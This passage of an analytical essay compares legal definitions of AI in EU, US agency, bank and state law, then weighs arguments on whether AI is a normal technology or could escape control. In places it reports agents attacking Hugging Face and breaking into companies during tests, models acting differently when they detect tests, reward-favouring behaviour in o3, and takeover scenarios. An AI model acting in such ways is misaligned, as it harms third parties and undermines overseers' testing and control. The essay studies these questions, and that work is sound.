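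ICCL has the better reading of the Act, but the lobbying history suggests that the Commission meant to help the banks. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. In June 2026 the German actuaries' association, DAV (2026), still thought that whether linear and logistic regression count as AI under the Act was open to interpretation.

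### The 2026 draft on high-risk systems

In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* without settling the matter. A system must be an AI system to be classified as high-risk, and the draft refers readers to the 2025 guidelines to determine whether it is one.

The pages on credit scoring explain what creditworthiness is, which loans count as essential, and when fraud-detection software is exempt, but they do not mention regression. One high-risk example is a system that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number to support a mortgage decision. The loan model fits that description exactly, provided that it counts as AI. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that the real difficulty for financial firms is often the earlier step of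 deciding whether a system is AI.

According to the European Parliament, amendments to the Act postpone lenders' duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. A lender that already uses a system when the duties begin need not comply unless it significantly changes the design. This gives lenders a reason to keep old models, even unfair ones, because rebuilding a regression to treat applicants more equally might bring it under the Act.

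### No system is too simple for a federal agency

American federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how they are run. The memorandum, also known as M-25-21, uses a definition of AI that Congress wrote in 2018. The definition covers, among other things, a system that can learn from experience and perform better when it receives data. OMB adds that "no system should be considered too simple to qualify as covered AI", so having few parameters, using a particular type of model or learning from little data does not exclude a system.

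That sentence settles whether the loan model counts as AI, and its drafters probably had such models in mind. Friedler and Selbst (2025) write in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the sentence keeps linear and logistic regression within scope because agencies sometimes use them for important decisions. Friedler contributed to the Biden administration's version of the memorandum. The Trump administration replaced that version in April 2025 but kept the sentence.

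One example is the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Care Assessment Need score, which ranks patients from 0 to 99 by their estimated risk of hospitalization or death within a set period. Friedler and Selbst quote the department's public inventory of AI, which describes the score as "a set of risk-stratifying logistic regression models". Doctors had been using the score for years before OMB wrote either memorandum.

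Because such models count as AI, the size of an agency's inventory is a poor measure of how much new technology it has. MeriTalk reports that the VA listed 367 uses of AI in 2025, up from 229 the year before. Of the 367, the department had already retired 72 and was still developing or buying 136.

Being on the list imposes few duties by itself. The heavier duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, health, or access to services such as credit. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. If the agency cannot manage the risks, it must stop using the system. OMB presumes that judging applications for federal loans is high-impact, so these duties would apply to the loan model at the agency that lends to farmers.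 They would probably also apply to the VA's score if doctors relied on it to decide on treatment, but perhaps not if a nurse used it as one of several reasons to phone a patient.

The OMB memorandum leaves out systems that follow only rules people wrote, however much harm they might do. It also binds only the executive branch. A state court that uses a logistic regression to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial does not have to follow it, even though OMB lists pretrial release decisions among the uses it presumes are high-impact.

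### Too new for the bank supervisors

American bank supervisors regulated statistical models long before the present AI boom, without deciding whether the models were AI. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered quantitative methods that use statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. Banks had to test and document their models and have independent experts look for faults.

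Fifteen years later, the supervisors replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The attached text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, now defines a model as a "complex quantitative method" and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this a narrower definition.

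A footnote in the American guidance says that its principles apply to "traditional statistical and quantitative models", as well as to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. These could include the loan model, even though it might not look complex because a clerk could run it in a spreadsheet. The supervisors excluded generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The American guidance therefore leaves out some AI because it is new, whereas a model may fall outside the European rules because it has been in use for a long time.

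A practical argument for the American choice is that chatbots may need different checks from models that predict defaults. Part of the guidance asks a bank to compare a model's outputs with what later happened. That is easy for a predicted default, because the borrower either repays or does not, but a chatbot's answer to a customer has no single outcome to compare it with. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

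Until regulators write more specific guidance, banks have less guidance for their newest systems than for their oldest. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Suppose the bank in Ohio has a language model read applicants' bank statements and estimate their spare income, which then becomes one of the twenty inputs to the loan model. The guidance covers the loan model, which is a regression, but not the language model. A careful bank would notice the problem when it checked the quality of its inputs, as the guidance recommends.

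The gap matters less than it would in a statute, because SR 26-2 is not enforceable for any kind of model. Supervisors say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if a bank breaks the law or engages in unsafe practices.

Applied to five kinds of program, the three texts give these results:

| Program | EU definition and guidelines | US federal agencies | US bank guidance |
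|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Disputed | In | In |
| Hand-written medical expert system | In | Out | Out |
| Minimax chess program | Out | Probably out | Out |
| Large language model | In | In | Out |
| Robodebt's division by 26 | Out | Out | Out |

No program counts as AI under all three definitions. The European Commission and OMB reach nearly opposite results on the expert system and the regression, because the Commission accepts knowledge that experts wrote down as a basis for inference, while OMB requires something more than human rules.

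### Rules that do not mention AI

Some older laws avoid the problem by regulating a decision, however it is made. The US Congress banned discrimination in lending by sex and marital status in 1974, and added race, age and other grounds in 1976. The Federal Reserve carried out the law through Regulation B, which has dealt with credit scoring since the 1970s.

Regulation B sorts lenders by the quality of their statistics rather than by whether their methods are advanced enough to be dangerous. A lender may call its scoring system "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" only if it built the system from the records of real applicants, used accepted statistical methods, and periodically rechecks its predictions. Such a lender may use age as an input, provided it does not count against people aged 62 or over. A loan officer who relies on personal judgement has less freedom to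 consider age.

A lender that refuses an application must also give specific reasons on request or in its notice, and a low score is not a sufficient reason. With a simple scoring system, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each question with the average:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 |
| Years at address | 20 | 22 |
| Missed payments | 5 | 30 |

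This applicant scored 25 points below average on missed payments and 15 below on income, the two largest shortfalls, so the lender should give those as the reasons. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on all the other inputs, so it has no fixed number of points. The lender has to estimate each input's contribution, and two estimation methods may produce different reasons. The lender has the same duty to the applicant in both cases, but the newer technique makes it harder to meet.

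European laws have instead restricted decisions based on automated processing. A French statute of 1978 forbade judges to base a ruling about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. The General Data Protection Regulation now gives people a qualified right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This right applies whether the processing uses a neural network or one line of arithmetic.

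A company could try to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by producing a score and leaving a person to sign the refusal. The Court of Justice considered this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision. Without needing to ask whether SCHUFA's formula was AI, the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

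California's privacy regulator has tried to close the same loophole. Its rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" cover computation that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. Spreadsheets are exempt unless a business uses them to replace human decisions, so the loan model is covered even if someone runs it in a spreadsheet. Businesses that already use covered technology must comply from January 2027.

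### Counting computations and dollars

By contrast, lawmakers wanted laws about the most powerful models to cover only a few developers, so they set numerical thresholds that no ordinary statistical model could reach.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each piece of text. By that estimate, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, needed about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. By the same estimate, training the twenty-weight loan model with a hundred passes through the data on 20,000 borrowers would take 240 million operations, and the threshold is about 400 quadrillion times that.

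California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. The governor's amendments brought it closer to California's law.

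A developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training starts, and an accountant can check the developer's revenue, but neither number measures danger. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with roughly the same amount of computing. As methods improve, developers will need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers, or let a model compute for longer when people use it, and the computing threshold may capture little of either. A revenue test spares small companies costs they might not be able to afford, but a small company could still build a dangerous model.

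### What should a law define?

The advantage of defining AI by technique is that a rule can target a problem the technique creates, such as a neural network whose reasons nobody can read. But this definition misses Robodebt, which used only division, and it leads to disputes about which systems count. A vendor could fit the loan model, round its weights to whole points, and sell the result as a list of rules that subtract 30 points for more than two missed payments and add 10 for owning a home. Nobody could tell from the finished list whether the numbers came from a committee or from data. Ernest Burgess's parole table would be just as hard to classify, since it combined his own choices with patterns in the records.

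For decisions about people, laws work better when they define the use rather than the technology. Such a rule can cover a regression, a neural network and a clerk with a calculator, and applicants care more about the decision than the method. Companies will try to describe the use differently, and the European Commission anticipates several ways of doing this in its 2026 draft. Under the draft, a provider cannot escape the high-risk category simply by adding a human reviewer. It also cannot split one system into harmless-looking parts, because regulators will assess the parts together, or exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service while advertising them elsewhere.

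The draft still leaves gaps. A system that only sets the interest rate on a loan is outside the credit-scoring category, even if it relies on a credit score, but an offer at 60% interest could deter an applicant as much as a refusal. Loans for holidays are also outside the category because the Commission does not consider them essential. Any list of uses also covers only the harms that somebody foresaw. The Dutch benefits model would fit on such a list, but a coding agent that breaks into another company's network is doing something its developer never offered as a use.

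For systems like that agent, lawmakers have more reason to consider capability, meaning what the system can do whether or not anyone intends it. But capability is hard to measure. A developer that tests carelessly may miss an ability, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A new tool or better scaffolding can also give an old model abilities it lacked when the developer tested it. And a capability test comes after training, when somebody could already steal the model.

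The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation in a model's training as a first estimate of its capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", but the developer can argue that its model does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its test results or number of users.

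## What does continuity with older systems prove about the dangers of AI?

Continuity with older systems proves very little by itself about the dangers of AI. To conclude that the risk is small because the method is old, one needs a further premise, such as that language models have no goals or that people will adopt them slowly. The argument that the risk is extreme because the ability is new also needs a further premise. Most of these premises are claims about particular systems and institutions, and events in 2026 have made several easier to test.

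### "It is only statistics, so it cannot be dangerous"

An article in the magazine Flux puts this argument in its everyday form. Its author sees "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word, sound or pixel to an AI with hostile intent. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a more careful version in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

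1. A large language model is a probability model of text, which developers fit to a huge collection of documents by maximum likelihood.
2. Such a model has no beliefs, desires or plans. It lacks even the kind of goal that a thermostat has.
3. Fearing that it will grow into an uncontrollable intelligence therefore makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

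Shalizi concludes that language models will not run wild, but not that they are harmless. He anticipates the objection that a user can tell a model to behave as an agent. He thinks the instruction only makes the model produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

The first step is accurate for pre-training but less accurate for later training. Shalizi notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims at a different distribution from the original text's. The second step may be true of the model but not of the system around it. If a model predicts what a skilled intruder would type next, and the scaffolding runs that prediction as a command, the computer under attack receives what an intruder would have sent. A coding agent as a whole also has a goal in the sense that a thermostat does, because it keeps changing the code until the tests pass.

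Harm does not require goals anyway, as Robodebt's division by 26 showed.

A method's origin offers some guidance, for example that a language model will do worst on subjects that are rare in its training text. But it does not settle what a finished system can do, because gradient descent can fit a comet's orbit, a spam filter or a coding agent. Arguing that a system is not dangerous because it is "only statistics" assumes that it can do only what its mathematical description makes obvious. The history of language models counts heavily against that assumption, since nobody could have predicted from GPT-3's training formula that it would be able to do sums. A method's origin does not show that a system is dangerous either, since nobody had reason to fear the neural networks that read cheques.

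### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a much stronger continuity argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, and they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

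The economic argument divides progress into inventing methods, building products from them, and getting people to use the products. Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages determine how fast progress happens. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on regression with a small set of hand-picked inputs, decades after more complex methods became available.

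One reason for the delay is that complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

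A technology can also be widely used but for only a small share of working time. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to a 25% gain for each hour of use. A gain of that size per hour does little for a whole economy until people use the tool for many more hours. For a related reason, the benefits of electricity hardly appeared in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

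This part of the thesis has held up fairly well. The journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) and accepted the thesis's account of the labour market. In November 2026 a speaker told a meeting of American historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). But Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, lists slow diffusion first among six theses he disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may explain its popularity but isn't evidence that it is wrong.

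Slow adoption makes AI safer only if harm can't happen before adoption, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves reject this premise for deliberate attacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to Thompson, they point out that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or satisfy a regulator first. A criminal can use a new model against a hospital on the day the model is released, even though the hospital may take ten years to adopt a new diagnostic tool.

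### Control without alignment

The case for safety therefore depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument, that danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and not from intelligence. They argue that a system, however capable, can do catastrophic damage only if it acquires enough power, and that people can prevent this with familiar tools. A company can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor its actions, make those actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs. Many of these ideas come from computer security and from system safety, the approach Nancy Leveson applied to air crashes. Society could then stay in control without first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. In their follow-up, they write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

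Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A system that misread orders so badly would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

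Narayanan and Kapoor also expect competition to hurt careless companies. They observe that among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety record and led the market, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise was due to close. But they admit that social media companies faced less pressure from customers and regulators, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation program caused a particular harm.

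The incidents of 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy, since proper isolation would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. But the incidents count against two of their premises. Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm to come mainly from deployment rather than development, yet both the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models happened during tests. They also expect a system to work reliably in less critical settings before anyone gives it real power. The tests were supposed to be such settings, but mistakes in configuring them gave the agents access to real companies. The controls were well known, but some leading AI developers failed to apply them properly.

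A defender can fairly answer that nobody died, outsiders investigated, and companies can now isolate their systems better. Engineers have made other technologies safer by learning from failures in this way. The remaining disagreement is whether every serious failure will be small enough to learn from.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations resolved the uncertainty. Alexander objects to creating such a category and then giving the risks in it low priority. The example supports his view more than theirs, because a 2% chance was a good reason for astronomers to keep observing the asteroid. But Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments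 to make reducing uncertainty a priority, so on this point the two sides differ mostly over what to do until the uncertainty is resolved.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that would count against their view if they failed. They doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple computer tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander sees no reason why evolution should have brought people close to the limit of such skills. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability is not fixed by biology, because people improve by using tools, including AI. This reply makes the forecasting prediction hard to test. If an AI system beats a team of forecasters and the team then matches it by consulting it, both sides can say they were right. The persuasion prediction is easier to test.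 AI systems have become strong persuaders in experiments, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns acts that require a real sacrifice, and they don't think small charitable donations are a good measure of that.

### The condition attached to "normal"

The biggest disagreement is about AI that improves AI. Alexander treats it as central, while Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed it in their original essay. They later argued that a system cannot remove external limits, such as the time a drug trial takes, by improving its own design.

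Narayanan has since made the thesis explicitly conditional. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he said he was not losing sleep over AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will study the prospects for self-improving AI, as well as adoption and its bottlenecks. They now describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences and resilience as the most neglected part.

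The condition makes the thesis easier to defend but less reassuring. Someone who fears a sudden break can agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until the break comes. To conclude that the risk is low, one must also argue that a break is unlikely or that external limits would contain it. The best evidence on whether a break is likely is METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, which falls well short of a break.

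Resilience means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer it to nonproliferation, which would keep most people from getting dangerous models. They argue that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay access by a few months at most, and that longer delays would require governments to control research and releases ever more tightly. American officials once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. They later gave up, and encryption now protects online banking.

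Kapoor and Narayanan's other precedent comes from computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which anyone can download, have long found software flaws on a scale that no person could match. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early years of computer worms were painful and that 15-year-olds brought down major websites. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

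This argument assumes that institutions will do what they are capable of doing. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame decades of accumulated obstacles to ordinary policymaking. If they are right, society could handle AI as it has handled earlier technologies but may not do so in time. They accept that holding back advanced models might help in the short run, but if institutions are that slow, a few months' delay would help more than they suggest, provided defenders used it to repair the weakest systems.

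The word "normal" has also caused problems. A legal review on the site Jotwell explains that the thesis is not an argument against laws on present harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs. The education writer Audrey Watters objects to the word for a different reason in her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). People have often built normal technologies that were dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this when they warn of inequality, surveillance and concentrated power.

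### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models with the earlier social technologies of writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than with minds. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and leaves out a great deal. A language model likewise condenses what millions of people have written. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with the many people whose letters were in the training data.

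Shalizi uses a story from the beginnings of AI to show how alike organisations and programs can be. In January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did not yet have the electronic computer they needed for their theorem prover, so they wrote its routines on index cards. They handed the cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one routine when called upon, and together they proved the theorems they were given.

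Farrell and colleagues conclude from this comparison that people should prepare for the kinds of trouble that print, markets and bureaucracies caused, such as misinformation, uniformity and shifts in power, rather than for rebellious machines. They argue that large models summarize human knowledge but do not perceive the world, revise their beliefs or form new goals as people do, and that making the models bigger will not change that.

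The claim about size may well be true, but it is the argument's weak point because developers did more than make models bigger. They also rewarded models for completing tasks and connected them to tools. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries another approach is acting on the world and responding to what happens, though it may not have goals in the way a person does. Farrell and colleagues allowed that future systems might be more like agents, but they did not expect those systems to develop from language models so soon.

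Farrell and Shalizi defend the view again in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight Institute, 2026). They describe language models as summaries of text that developers have adjusted to carry out more complex tasks. They also cite research by Hägele and colleagues suggesting that models become "hot messes" as they reason for longer, and that making them larger does not readily fix this. This research is better evidence about the danger than the models' statistical origin, because it concerns behaviour. A system that becomes incoherent is less likely to carry out a long plan against anyone. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face continued for days and divided up the work, so being incoherent some of the time does not rule out sustained action.

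Even if Farrell and colleagues are right about what large models are, the comparison is not very comforting. They say themselves that it raises the potential impact of AI. Two past disasters did not require a machine or an institution with a will of its own. Central banks reduced the economy to a few key figures, paid little attention to housing, and did not see the 2008 financial crisis coming. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

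People took a long time to limit the harm from earlier social technologies. Campaigners and legislators had to establish libel law, election law and deposit insurance, and then keep revising them. Anyone who concludes that AI is manageable has to assume that its harms will also come slowly enough for people to develop such protections. A bureaucracy also depends on staff who can refuse an order, leak a document or deliberately work slowly. In 1983, for example, Stanislav Petrov decided not to trust the Soviet warning system. Investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person among the hundreds that joined the Hugging Face attack. An organisation staffed by such agents would lack this safeguard, which older bureaucracies had without anyone designing it.

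### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many critics think that fear of future AI draws attention away from people whom ordinary automated systems are already harming. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called for an end to talk of an AI "doomsday", and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru described such talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. Farrell and colleagues say that stories about superintelligent agents distract from real problems. Sinha made a similar complaint in September 2026, writing that safety fears had "completely hijacked" public discussion that month. Sinha attributes this to the attack on Hugging Face and to a researcher's warning, on leaving Anthropic, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The attack had already happened, so present harms and future dangers are harder to separate than they were in 2023.

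In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) test the argument that talk about extinction distracts from present harms. The argument rests on four supposed effects of such talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who write laws about systems that do not exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that the talk causes any of the four. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in one year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. They also argue that attention is not a fixed quantity, though they accept that the two concerns sometimes compete. For example, someone worried about bias might spend a limited budget on cleaning the training data, which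 might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those harms were.

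Items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms after reading about extinction | Change from control group |
|---|---|
| Capability, first study (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 |
| Seriousness, second study (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 |
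| Seriousness, third study (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.11, possibly chance |

The critics would predict the fall in the second study, but it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. The larger third study did not reproduce it. In every group of that study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

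The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about legislators and charities, whose time and money are more limited. In the European Union, rules for the makers of general-purpose models already apply, but legislators have postponed the main duties for high-risk uses. A supporter of the distraction claim could cite this, but fear of superintelligence is an unlikely explanation for the delay, which businesses wanted for their own reasons.

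Even if the claim were true, it would be about how to divide attention and would not show that the larger danger is unreal. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, draws on a principle of risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a reason to look into a possible catastrophe, but not to neglect a harm that is certain and easy to prevent. For example, averaging a student's yearly income over 26 fortnights was wrong whatever happens with superintelligence, and stopping it required no alignment research.

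### The case for a break

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the past is a bad guide to very capable AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reason roughly like this:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them and do not design their inner workings.
2. Many different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training, so a trained system will probably end up with aims that nobody chose.
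3. A system far more capable than people would pursue those aims by taking resources and preventing anyone from stopping it.
4. Engineers normally make things safe by learning from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from this one.

They conclude that no one should build such a system with anything like present methods, and they call for an international halt. They illustrate the second step with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception.

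Few researchers dispute the first step. The second step has some support in the experiments on OpenAI's o3, whose choices favoured its grader more and its users less as training went on. But training also produces much of the behaviour developers want. Some models rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, which a system with thoroughly alien aims could manage only by hiding them well. The evidence suggests that training gives developers imperfect control over a model's behaviour, but it does not show how the imperfections would change in a much more capable system.

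Continuity with older technology is supposed to end at the fourth step, for a statistical reason. Suppose a machine completes 1,000 trials without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An engineer can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. But the calculation holds only if later use resembles the trials. It does not hold if a system behaves better because it recognises a test, or if it later gains abilities that give it new ways to fail. A perfect record among systems too weak to escape human control therefore does not directly measure the safety of a system that could escape.

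One reply is that AI capability has grown gradually, so each generation is only somewhat stronger than the last and its failures help people prepare for the next. The incidents of 2026 seem to fit this account, since they were serious enough to alarm developers but small enough to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that, however small the steps, some system would still be the first able to defeat everyone's attempts to correct it, and the safeguards would have to work on that system the first time. The two sides disagree about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Anthropic's simulations don't settle this, because the newer models that did less harm also identified their surroundings as simulated.

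Other critics believe that people would have many chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once suggested that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, mainly about misuse.

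Swoboda and colleagues distinguish chances that come before anyone builds a superintelligence from those that come after. They doubt the later ones, because a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, and could use those skills to obtain resources or avoid a shutdown. But this reply relies heavily on the definition. It describes what would follow if such a system existed, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. Pinker's advice not to build one is also what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, so it is not really a reply to them.

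A related argument is that AI becomes dangerous only through human recklessness, malice or gullibility, so society should work on those and need not study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing these failings would prevent many harms. They object that if the decision to build the machine also counts as a human failing, then every possible disaster involves one, and the claim is true but useless. Someone would still have to study how a takeover might happen to know which failings matter most.

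The case for a break with older systems therefore depends not only on new abilities but also on the premises that someone will build a system able to overcome all its safeguards at once, and that its first serious failure would be irreversible. No incident so far comes close to demonstrating this. None of the agents on METR's incident list effectively disabled its monitors. That record is reassuring about the agents of 2026 but, given the reasoning about trials, much less so about their successors.

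### Warnings from 1951 and 1965

Alan Turing expressed the worry before the field had a name. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, he said that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a radio talk the same year, he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power "at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled. In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned about the purposes people put into machines.

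In 1965 Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

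Good's conclusion needs a premise about the size of each improvement. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability:

| Size of each gain compared with the one before | Total gain after ten redesigns | Total gain in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 45 | 50 |
| The same | 100 | No limit, but steady growth |
| 1.2 times | 260 | No limit, and ever faster growth |

Each machine is better than the last in all three cases, but only the third case is an explosion. Shalizi complains that people who fear superintelligence take "it keeps increasing" to mean "it goes to infinity", and the first row shows why that is a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gains to run into external limits. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that developers may soon be able to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor, which would "utterly transform the economy".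 METR's one assessment of Anthropic does not provide enough evidence to distinguish between these cases.

Farrell and Shalizi argue against the idea by pointing to its history. They trace today's debates to 1990s science fiction, in particular to Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on a coming "Singularity". Shalizi adds that people were already joking about a computer that becomes God in the 1950s, when computers could do very little. He takes this as a sign that people like to make up myths about such machines.

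The dates do not quite fit the first claim, because Vinge was quoting Good, who had written in a technical publication almost thirty years earlier. The dates also weaken the theory that the worry began as marketing, since neither Turing nor Good had an AI company to promote. Executives may still use the worry as marketing now.

Shalizi is more convincing about the story's appeal, and the people who tell it have a poor record on timing. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His mistake is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the warning, because he was describing what would happen once such a machine existed, and nobody built one that century to test his claim.
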